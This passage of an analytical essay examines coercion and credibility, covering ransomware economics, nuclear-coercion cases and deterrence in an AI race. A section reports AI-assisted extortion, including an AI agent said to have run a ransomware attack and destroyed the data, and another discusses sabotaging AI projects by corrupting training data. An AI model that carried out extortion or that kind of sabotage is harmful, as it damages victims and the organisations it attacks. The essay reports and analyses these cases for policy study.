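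Lewis considered the same question for the Air Force and concluded that revealing a secret capability in a crisis would rarely, if ever, be worthwhile. A new technology mostly impresses specialists, and their alarm may be diluted or distorted before it reaches the leaders who decide. Countries usually get into crises for political reasons, which a change in the military balance does not remove. Even if the crisis ends, the rival will then develop a countermeasure. Lewis thought a capability would have to be unforeseen, startling, still secret and predictable in its effect on the enemy for the revelation to work. Lewis doubted that anything since the atomic bomb had met all four conditions, and Stalin pretended not to be impressed even by the bomb.

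The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues ask when revealing a capability would help if the rival interprets the reveal correctly, and Lewis doubts that the rival will. Lewis has the better case on whether a reveal would work in practice, because Jensen and colleagues' model assumes correct interpretation, which is the step most likely to fail.

Appearances can mislead even experts. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than American ships that carried better weapons out of sight. Reactions to China's parades are also hard to interpret. According to War on the Rocks, China used to hide new weapons to avoid provoking a joint response. In 2015 it began to parade missiles that could threaten American ships and the base on Guam. Before China's parade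 in September 2025, FlightGlobal reported that American commanders were not intimidated. Defense One (2025) judged afterwards that China had succeeded in conveying its growing strength. Commanders are unlikely to admit to being intimidated, so their public statements don't show whether the parades worked.

Lewis was more hopeful about occasional disclosures in quieter times. A rival that has been surprised a few times may start to worry about what else it has missed, and its leaders may stop trusting their own staff's estimates. This is close to Neuman and Poznansky's argument, but the effect builds up over years and makes the rival more cautious in general, so it would be of little use to someone with a particular demand and a deadline.

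Disclosure can also remove uncertainty that helps the coercer. *When Uncertainty Deters*, a conference paper on Russia and China, argues that an untested military gets some extra deterrence from other states' uncertainty about how well it would perform. It loses that extra deterrence once it fights, even if it performs as well as expected. A coercer may therefore do better to show nothing if its target already imagines the worst.

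### When one disclosure is strong evidence

A target should take a disclosure most seriously when an actor with no other capabilities would have been foolish to make it. Suppose a government receives a modest demand along with details of an exploitable flaw in its power grid. The flaw was hard to find, nobody else seems to know of it, and engineers can fix it within a week. A bluffer would have given up its only weapon for very little, so the sender probably has others.

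The evidence is much weaker if the sender was about to lose the flaw anyway, for example because the software's maker was preparing an update. Mahnken recommends this kind of disclosure as a way to get some last value from a fading capability. The evidence is also weak if anyone can buy a similar flaw, because disclosing it then shows little more than a willingness to pay for one. The attacker who threatened South Korea's reactors gave up even less by publishing stolen documents. A sender can give up less still by only announcing a capability, as when a company describes an AI system that it has not released.

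Even strong evidence that the sender has an arsenal may not show that it can threaten this particular target. To play down the risk that revealing one tool will expose the rest, Neuman and Poznansky quote Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that such tools often have to be "handcrafted" for a specific target. But if each tool fits only one target, revealing a flaw in the power grid is poor evidence that the sender can also get into the banks. If the tools share methods, the disclosure is better evidence, but the target can use what it learns to find and fix the other flaws. The most convincing disclosure would therefore be a second flaw, in a different system of the same target and with a different way in, but the sender would then have used up two capabilities before receiving anything in return.

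## The case from ransomware that the attack itself can be the proof

A ransomware gang can make its victims believe it without revealing anything beforehand. It gets into a company's network, encrypts the files so nobody there can read them, and only then announces itself and offers to sell the key. The victim already has the proof when the demand arrives. Jun argued in 2021 that extortion by encryption therefore avoids the cyber commitment problem, and that states could use it to win political concessions as well as money. Victims have since become much less willing to pay, mostly for reasons other than doubt about what the gangs can do.

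### Sieges, bombing and encryption

South Korea's nuclear operator was threatened with an attack and had until Christmas to prepare for it. A ransomware attacker gives no such warning and only has to stay hidden until the files are encrypted. The victim can then fix the vulnerability the attacker used, but doing so doesn't decrypt the files.

Jun compares encryption with older ways of hurting people until they give in. A besieging army has to feed and pay its soldiers every day, and its commander can decide to go home at any time, so the town has some reason to hold out. Encryption keeps doing harm without further spending or effort by the attacker, so a gang has little reason to relent. Jun describes this as tying the attacker's hands, though it isn't quite what Fearon meant, because a gang that relents faces no penalty.

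Bombing has a different weakness. The attacker can't give back the buildings already destroyed and can only offer to spare the rest, so the target has less reason to surrender as the bombing continues. Malware that wipes hard drives has the same weakness. Encryption disables a whole city's systems at once, but the attacker can still offer a key that, at least in theory, restores all of them.

A victim whose files have been encrypted has almost no doubt about the attacker's capability, so *q* in the decision rule is close to 1. The harm continues by default if the victim refuses to pay, so *r* is also close to 1. *H* is what the victim still stands to lose without the key, and *s* is the chance that the files stay locked even if the victim pays. If *H* is 100 and *s* is 0.1, the victim should pay up to 90. With the same *H* and *s*, the convincing demonstration in the earlier table justified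 a concession of at most 45.

Victims can still reduce *H*. A company with intact backups can restore its files without the key. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) describes how gangs that target large organisations therefore try to reach the backups before encrypting anything.

*H* also shrinks over time. Suppose a company without its files would lose 5 a day for twenty days, or 100 in total. A working key is worth 100 on the first day but only 50 after ten days, because it can't recover the business already lost. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds this decline into a bargaining model, so the most a gang can hope to collect falls with every round. Jun's comparison of encryption to bombing therefore fits less well on the first day, when a key can still prevent the whole loss, than by the third week, when most of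 the loss is permanent.

### Whether the gang will keep its word

Jun accepts that encryption leaves the usual problem of assurance, since the key may not work and the gang may come back next month.

Zhang and colleagues' model has one term for trust, the victim's belief that the attacker will deliver after payment, and another for the belief that the attacker will punish a refusal. The solution starts from the last move, when the gang has the money and can either release the files, which takes a little effort, *c*, or delete them, which takes almost none. If no future victim will hear about it, the gang deletes them. A rational victim can work this out in advance and refuses to pay, however certain it is that the gang will carry out its threat.

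The result changes if word gets around. Let *g* be what the gang gains in trust by releasing the files and *l* what it loses by cheating, both measured in future income. The gang now releases the files when

*g + l > c*

and the victim pays, as long as the ransom is less than the data is worth and no more than it can afford. A gang in this model needs a name that people recognise, and it needs later victims.

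Ryan and colleagues work out what this does to the price. In their model the victim values its data at *x*, and the key works with probability *β*, because encryption done in a hurry can damage files beyond repair. The gang demands *R* and the victim offers a smaller sum, *C*. The gang accepts with probability (*C/R*)*ᵃ*, where *a* measures how readily it walks away from a low offer. Compared with losing the data outright, the victim expects to gain (*C/R*)*ᵃ* × (*βx − C*), and it does best by offering

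*C = βx × a / (a + 1)*

unless the demand is already lower than that. Take data worth 100 and a key that works nine times in ten. Against a fairly patient gang, with *a* at 1, the victim should offer 45. Against a touchy one, with *a* at 3, it should offer 67.5. If the touchy gang's keys work only half the time, the offer drops to 37.5, so a bad reputation for decryption can cancel out everything that a reputation for aggression gained. Walking away does cost a gang that ransom. Ryan and colleagues suggest that it does so anyway to keep later victims from making low offers.

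Real victims have some evidence about whether a gang will keep its promise. Gangs often decrypt a few files for free, and Jun suggests that they could also show a victim how they broke in, or even offer a patch. This would be an odd use of disclosure compared with the previous section, because the gang would be giving up a way in to make its promise believable, not its threat. Professional negotiators also keep records of how particular groups behave. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) lists what an established group leaves behind, including its pricing, its habits with leaks and how well its decryption tools work. Veeam sees many of these cases because it owns Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion.

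A good record can still mislead. In January 2020 Coveware was handling a small case involving Dharma, a ransomware brand known for predictable outcomes, when the attackers vanished for several weeks. They came back saying that a virus had made the whole team sick and that some members could no longer do their part. Coveware thought this was a lazy excuse. A few months later, it traced the group to China and decided that they had probably caught Covid-19.

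The records are also getting less useful because there are many more names to track. The security firm GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). In the same quarter, the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity observed by Check Point, another security firm (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). A victim facing an unknown gang has to guess at *s*, and the gang has little reputation to lose by cheating.

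### Stolen data and the promise to delete it

Many gangs now copy a victim's files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies, a tactic known as double extortion. Some skip the encryption. Attackers took data in 76 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. Theft is quicker than encryption and less noticeable, and backups don't protect against it.

Threatening to leak stolen files, though, lacks most of what made encryption effective as coercion. A victim that buys a decryption key can test it immediately, but one that pays for deletion gets only a chat message saying that the files are gone, and nothing that happens later can confirm it. A leak also can't be undone, so the gang, like the bomber, can only promise not to do the harm it threatens.

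For years advisers assumed that large gangs would delete stolen data once paid, because their business depended on it. When British and American police and their partners seized the systems of LockBit, one of the largest gangs, in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) treats this as proof that the advice, which nobody had been able to check, had been wrong all along. The finding also shows a gap in the reputation models, which assume that cheating reduces a gang's future income. If victims can't detect the cheating, the gang loses nothing until police find the data.

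Even a gang that intends to keep its promise may be unable to. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second group then posted samples and made its own demands, apparently after breaking into Icarus. Later that year a leak exposed the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) notes that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet.

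With stolen data, victims may have reason to doubt the capability too. *Deception in double extortion ransomware attacks* (Tom Meurs and colleagues, 2024) models a gang that knows whether it has copied any data and a victim that doesn't. With realistic values in the model, gangs tend to claim a theft whether or not there was one, so the victim learns very little from the claim alone. The gang, in turn, doesn't know what the data is worth to the victim. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the results, this uncertainty lowers what the gang can expect to gain and what it demands, while a victim that lets slip how valuable its data is will face a higher ransom demand.

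Attacks by the gang CL0P come close to a repeated test, because the gang has several times exploited a zero-day in widely used business software to steal data from many companies at once. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates how many of those companies paid.

| Software CL0P exploited | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
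|---|---|---|
| GoAnywhere (2023) | 100–150 | close to 20% |
| MOVEit (2023) | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo (2024) | several hundred | none recorded |

CL0P was no less capable by the third campaign, and its victims had even more reason to believe that it had their files, but they had learned that paying did them little good. By late September 2026, CL0P had named about 71 victims of another campaign, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments.

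Some stolen data still commands a high price. GuidePoint attributes CL0P's latest failure to its theft of engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal details. ShinyHunters, which only steals data, has collected an average of about $600,000 from the victims known to have paid in 2026. Law firms extorted by the Silent Ransom Group paid enough to help push the average payment recorded by Coveware to $1.9 million in the second quarter, even though only 15 per cent of victims of data theft alone paid anything.

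### How many victims pay

Veeam publishes the longest series, which gives yearly averages from Coveware's own cases. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives separate estimates by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, starting with 2022.

| Year | Paid, Coveware's cases | Paid, Chainalysis estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | – |
| 2020 | 70% | – |
| 2021 | 49% | – |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
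| 2023 | 37% | 72% |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% |
| 2025 | 24% | 28% |

In 2026 Coveware's payment rate was 23 per cent in the first quarter and 19 per cent in the second, the lowest on record. It rose slightly in the third, to just over 20 per cent. GuidePoint's rate for the third quarter was just under 21 per cent, down from 50 per cent a year earlier, but it is based on only 29 cases, about six of which ended in payment.

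Surveys find much higher payment rates. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries and found that 48 per cent of victims whose data was encrypted paid, close to the average for the past four years. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a Proofpoint survey that found 54 per cent paying worldwide. Even among firms that handle incidents, the trend isn't uniform. S-RM's payment rate rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to Sim's *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out*. Verizon's 2026 figure falls in between, with 69 per cent refusing to pay, according to Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026).

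The payment rates differ partly because each source counts different victims. Coveware advises its clients against paying in most cases. The Chainalysis rate depends on the number of attacks that gangs claim on their own websites, which victims haven't confirmed, so the sudden drop in 2025 may partly reflect more boasting. Most importantly for Jun's argument, Sophos counted only victims whose data was encrypted. Coveware's 19 per cent includes theft-only cases, so its encryption victims must have paid more often than that. If the share of encryption victims who pay has stayed at about half for four years, then encryption still works roughly as Jun described, and the other rates fell partly because gangs switched to theft alone, which is a weaker threat.

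That explains part of the decline, but probably not all of it. The payment rate Coveware reports had already fallen by more than a third between 2019 and 2021. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis credits better incident response and growing pressure from regulators. A few governments have even banned some payments. Police action has also broken up large gangs into smaller ones, whose badly made malware defenders can sometimes undo without a key. In SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*, Coveware gives similar credit to the police, lawyers and security staff.

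Total payments have fallen much less than the share of victims who pay. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) cites US Treasury data showing that reported payments rose 77 per cent to $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell in 2024. Chainalysis traced $892 million in payments for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025, and expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. Gangs can evidently tolerate a high rate of refusal if they attack enough people.

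### Extortion run with AI

AI makes it easier to attack many people. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says some were higher. The case is evidence that one person with AI can threaten many organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts but gave no figures for payments, so the case doesn't show whether the threats worked.

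In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack it called JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the first that an AI agent had planned and carried out from start to finish. The agent encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote the ransom note. Sysdig soon qualified this account, saying that a person had set up the operation, supplied some of the stolen credentials and chosen the victim, according to *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian).

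It also lost the data, according to *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026), so paying could not have brought anything back. In Ryan and colleagues' terms, *β* was zero. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a follow-up campaign used a program built to destroy AI model files. If that becomes common, victims of AI-run attacks will have good reason to assume that their files are gone and not to pay.

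Intrusions are getting faster. GuidePoint's report cites a campaign in which one actor used hundreds of AI agents against print-management servers and compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. GuidePoint expects more attacks on organisations that were once too small to be worth a human attacker's time. These victims may have weaker backups, which would favour the attackers, but they will often be dealing with someone who has no track record.

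### Conti and Costa Rica

The best-known case of a gang trying to coerce a national government is Conti's attack on Costa Rica in 2022. In April, Conti, a large Russian-speaking gang, broke into the finance ministry, stole data, encrypted systems and demanded $10 million. President Carlos Alvarado's government refused, and the attacks spread to other public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves took over as president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. Conti doubled its demand to $20 million and said it meant to overthrow the government by cyber attack. It also urged Costa Ricans to protest in the streets until their leaders paid, but Chaves refused too.

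Chaves said that the attacks had affected 27 institutions, nine of them badly. The tax and customs systems stayed down until June, traders used paper forms instead, and estimates of business losses ran to about $30 million a day. Conti published much of what it had stolen. At the end of May a different gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals.

On those estimates, even the doubled ransom was less than a single day's losses. Nobody could doubt that Conti was able to lock a ministry's systems, so Costa Rica must have refused for other reasons. Paying would have shown every other gang that Costa Rica pays, so *D* in the decision rule was far larger than the ransom demanded. Conti's promises had also become less credible. In February it had declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which someone leaked its internal chats and many victims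 stopped paying for fear of breaching sanctions. Conti had proved that it could stop a customs system, but this fell far short of proving that it could overthrow the government.

Conti's attack on Costa Rica may not have been a serious attempt at extortion. Conti began to shut down its own infrastructure on 19 May, days after its most extreme threats. AdvIntel, a security firm that had been watching the gang, argued that its leaders had already decided to retire the name and wanted a spectacle to cover their members' move to other groups. If so, Costa Rica is good evidence that a government can endure a great deal of this kind of harm, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to a coercer who badly wanted something and planned to keep operating.

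### From money to political concessions

Jun thinks that states will eventually try the same thing. A country like Iran or North Korea, which has powerful rivals and fairly weak conventional forces, could use encryption to hold a pipeline or a factory hostage without first winning a battle. Jun expects this to win small concessions rather than a surrender, such as getting an ally of the United States to stop enforcing American sanctions.

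Jun models this on Iran's seizure of a South Korean tanker in January 2021, when Iran was demanding $7 billion that South Korean banks had frozen. In Jun's account, South Korea released $1 billion in exchange for the crew. The case doesn't fit encryption well, because Iran was holding people as well as property, South Korea could see whether the crew had been returned, and the money already belonged to Iran.

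Jun responds to the objection that governments worry more than companies about looking weak by saying that a coercer can ask for less or offer something in return. In Sophos's survey, 72 per cent of state and local governments paid ransoms, more than in any other sector, which lends Jun's reply some support. But they were paying money to criminals, often under pressure to restore public services, and none had to change a policy.

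Another objection is that a state would be easier to identify and punish than a gang. A demand to unfreeze Iranian funds, for example, would more or less identify Iran as the attacker. Jun answers that states have launched more destructive cyber attacks despite the risk, and that the Barbary rulers of North Africa lived off piracy for decades without hiding who they were, though Jun also mentions that the United States went to war with them over it. Hansel and Silomon (2024), in *Ransomware as a threat to peace and security*, also worry that a government might blame the wrong state for an attack, or that an attacker's mistake might do more harm than intended, and that either could start an unplanned conflict.

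*Taking Data Hostage* (Kato, 2022) comes closest to answering Jun directly. Kato studied how ransomware might work between states and agrees that it makes threats more credible, but concludes that the need to assure targets they will get their data back would limit ransomware to narrow uses. Jun's position later sounded less sweeping. According to the abstract of a talk in UMD College of Information's *(Video) Sociotechnical Cybersecurity Speaker Series* (2023), the success of cyber coercion depends on the situation, not on universal features of cyberspace.

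Criminals also have an advantage over states, because a gang that fails with four victims out of five can still make a good living from the fifth. A state that wants a particular government to change a particular policy can't make up for failure by succeeding with other targets, and each failure would expose it to reprisals.

A ransom is final once the victim has paid it, and a company can often pay quietly, but a government that dropped its sanctions in exchange for a decryption key could restore them the day after its computers came back. The attacker would therefore want to keep some leverage, perhaps by staying inside the network or keeping copies of the data, and a government that expected this would have less reason to comply. The political demands most like a ransom are those a target can meet once and not take back, such as freeing a prisoner or releasing frozen funds, and they avoid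 part of this problem.

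## The case that targets resist because no promise would protect them

A target that fully believes a threat may still refuse, because it expects the coercer to make further demands or do the harm anyway. Some researchers argue that an impressive demonstration worsens this fear and so can reduce what the coercer gains.

In the decision rule, *s* is the chance that the target suffers the harm even if it complies. The convincing demonstration in the first table, with *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.1, justified a concession of up to 45. If a more alarming display raises *r* to 0.9 but also raises *s* to 0.6, the most the target should concede falls to 27, even though it is now much surer that refusing will bring an attack. Because *r* cannot go above 1, a coercer whom everyone already believes has little to gain from another display and may lose a good deal if it raises *s*.

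### Power and restraint

Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro developed this argument in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). A powerful state expects to do well in a war, so it is more willing to fight over today's demand and to threaten war over another one next year. The target knows this, so the state's power makes its threat more believable but its promise of restraint less believable. A coercer can partly make up for this with a record of leaving alone those who complied.

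They tested the idea in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces nearby if it refuses. Each respondent read, at random, that experts thought either China or the United States was stronger in the region, and that China had either kept an earlier deal to share other islands with Vietnam or later pressed Vietnam for more.

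| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in its assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Respondents did think a stronger China was less likely to leave American forces alone after a concession, as the theory predicts. But power raised the credibility of the threat about twice as much as it lowered the credibility of the assurance, so on balance it made respondents less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power could still make the threat much more credible. They think more power might hurt a coercer whose threat was already credible, but the experiment didn't test that.

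The study also tested a description of military power rather than a demonstration, and it did so on members of the public who had nothing to lose. It is good evidence that people associate power with broken promises, but weak evidence about how often that association decides a real crisis.

Sechser had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in work from 2010, which Cebul and colleagues summarise. Sechser argued that weak states defy strong ones to gain a reputation for toughness, which might deter further demands. A later study of many disputes found that targets resisted more often when the coercer was nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances, all of which make another demand more likely. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and so gains nothing by giving up what it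 still has.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If targets are protecting their reputations, a coercer might do better to choose an issue unlike anything it could demand later, because a concession would then be weak evidence of what else the target might give up. If targets simply expect more demands, the coercer has to show that something will limit its ambitions or its power.

The way a coercer demonstrates its capability may also affect whether the target resists. Max Abrahms argued in 2013, writing about terrorism, that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so the violence that makes a threat believable also makes governments doubt that any concession would end the violence. If he is right, attacking a real victim may prove the coercer's resolve but also convince the target that complying is pointless.

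### Four nuclear programmes and an oil embargo

Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even a coercer that intends to keep its word may be unable to. It may have tied the same punishment to several demands, so that meeting one does not spare the target. Its allies or its own legislature may punish the target anyway. Or the target's concession may reveal something so incriminating that the coercer changes its mind.

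In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required them to give up nuclear weapons, because they believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue even if they signed. The Obama administration avoided this problem with Iran by separating the nuclear demands and sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Congress accepted limits on its say over lifting sanctions, Israel decided against air strikes, and Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme in 2015.

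Iraq worried more about what a concession would reveal. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that during the 1990s Iraq tried to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes. Saddam stopped cooperating after concluding that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq could go from 20 per cent compliance to 70 per cent and be treated as if it had done nothing.

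Libya is the most useful case for judging demonstrations. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed what the United States was prepared to do, and Pauly thinks it made Muammar Qaddafi more willing to consider a deal. But Qaddafi still suspected that the Americans and British would disarm him and then attack. The two governments spent months keeping out people who might wreck the agreement, and privately showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the A. Q. Khan network, which smuggled nuclear technology. This also demonstrated a capability, but it was reassuring because if the two governments already knew so much, Qaddafi could confess without revealing anything new that would make them want to punish him.

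Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme, and in 2011 the United States and its allies intervened against his government. Iran still agreed to a nuclear deal in 2015, which suggests that a careful assurance can overcome a bad record. But the United States left that deal in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so the next target will have more reason to doubt such an assurance.

Pauly concludes that targets in these cases more often resisted because they doubted the coercer's assurances than because they doubted its threats. That seems right for the four programmes, though secret weapons projects are where one would most expect it. Another explanation for the evidence is that a coercer sometimes separates its demands by dropping the largest one, such as regime change, and the target may then give in because it has less to lose. Pauly accepts that this happened in some of the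 cases.

Pauly also applies the argument to Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, and cut it off to restrain Japanese expansion. Japan offered concessions in late August, and President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. When talks resumed in November, the Americans added ten more. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and that Japan would grow weaker every month without oil. They attacked even though they knew how much stronger the United States was. Pauly allows that no theory of coercion can fully explain the choices of a fanatical military government, but the calculation that waiting would only make things worse was not irrational in itself.

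### When the coercer's lead is growing

The same calculation applies more strongly to a rival that may soon have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Once it had that lead, nobody could punish it for breaking the promises it makes today.

An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a rival's choices. States A and B split 100 a year evenly and expect to do so for ten years. But after the first year A may gain a decisive advantage, and would then take everything. B can wreck A's project now at a cost of *c*, including any reprisals, and keep the even split. That leaves B with 500 − *c*. Let *d* be B's estimate of the chance that A will gain the advantage and use it. If B waits, it can expect 500 − 450*d*, so it does better by attacking when

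*d > c / 450*

If B would lose only 20 by attacking, a chance of a little over 4 per cent justifies the attack. If B would lose 300, because the attack might start a serious war, it should wait unless the chance is more than two-thirds. A doesn't want to lose its project and would promise to go on sharing, but B has no reason to believe the promise. A could hand over its whole share of the first year, but that is only 50, and B stands to lose 450.

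A state that demonstrates a powerful new AI system can raise *d* by convincing its rivals that this is their last year to stop it.

Good behaviour in the meantime gives targets only limited reassurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a rising state which plans to exploit others later has a strong incentive to cooperate while they can still hurt it. Its rivals therefore can't learn much about its intentions from its restraint now. Threats don't have this problem, because a state will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

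*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this logic against proposals that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant this, but reply that China and Russia would then see the project as a threat to their survival. They might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish.

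According to this argument, a racing state is safe only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they might win the race themselves. A public demonstration could remove all three protections at once.

### Sabotage of AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to act before anyone reaches a decisive lead. They think a state that falls behind is in danger whether the leader controls its superintelligence or loses control of it. Rivals will therefore disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and every state will know this in advance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

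A rival would probably start with spying and covert sabotage, as the makers of Stuxnet did in Iran. It could corrupt training data, for instance, or quietly degrade a model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and ultimately bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff might still get in.

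MAIM is a form of coercion, so it also needs an assurance. To slow down, a state has to believe that its rivals won't race ahead and will leave its ordinary data centres alone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, agreements not to fortify data centres, and a shared understanding of how a confrontation would escalate.

The historical parallels are not very close. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither target had nuclear weapons at the time. A Chinese or Russian strike on American data centres would hit a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

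Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, split the argument into three claims and gave each a rough probability, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
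- The United States then backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Together these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show how quickly a plausible argument weakens when it needs several things to be true. Delaney is doubtful partly because AI improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models.

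Other critics doubt that AI could produce a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, and that a single missile could do intolerable damage. Even a very capable AI system has no reliable way into computers disconnected from every network. Weisiger concludes that preventive war should be unlikely if leaders share this view.

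That condition matters because *d* stands for what the rival believes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces from AI, but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI makes such fears hard to settle because nobody can count its capabilities the way they can count missiles in satellite images.

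The sceptics have the better case on bombing. A strike on a nuclear power's territory could harm the attacker so much that it would be justified only if disaster were nearly certain otherwise. They are less convincing on covert sabotage. States already practise it, and a rival might consider it worthwhile even if it thought a decisive advantage fairly unlikely.

If so, making data centres harder to sabotage might not make everyone safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that rivals who could no longer use cyberattacks could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to deter conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*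 proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the example, resilience makes a successful attack harder, but it doesn't reduce the rival's fear of what will happen if it waits.

A state that has the lead might also attack its rivals. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely. But they thought a state was more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Rivals who watched a successful demonstration would then have to worry about an attack on their own projects as well as later demands.

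### How a leading state could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They begin with Quek's (2021) four kinds of costly signal, two of which Fearon had already described.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example | Main weakness as an assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
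| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow | The penalty may be smaller than the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may come to look trivial |

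Sunk costs can make an ordinary threat credible because a bluffer has less to gain from showing resolve than a determined state does. They work badly for reassuring a rival because a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack before it is ready. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces.

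Tied hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is very large. In the model, an aggressive state gains *V* from using its advantage and loses *m* by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. When it is, the rival still doesn't learn whether the state is aggressive or restrained, but it doesn't need to, because either type will keep the promise.

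Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that could defeat them all. A sum of money that seems huge today might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. Even a sincere promise can be unreliable, because leaders are replaced or their aims change as they gain power.

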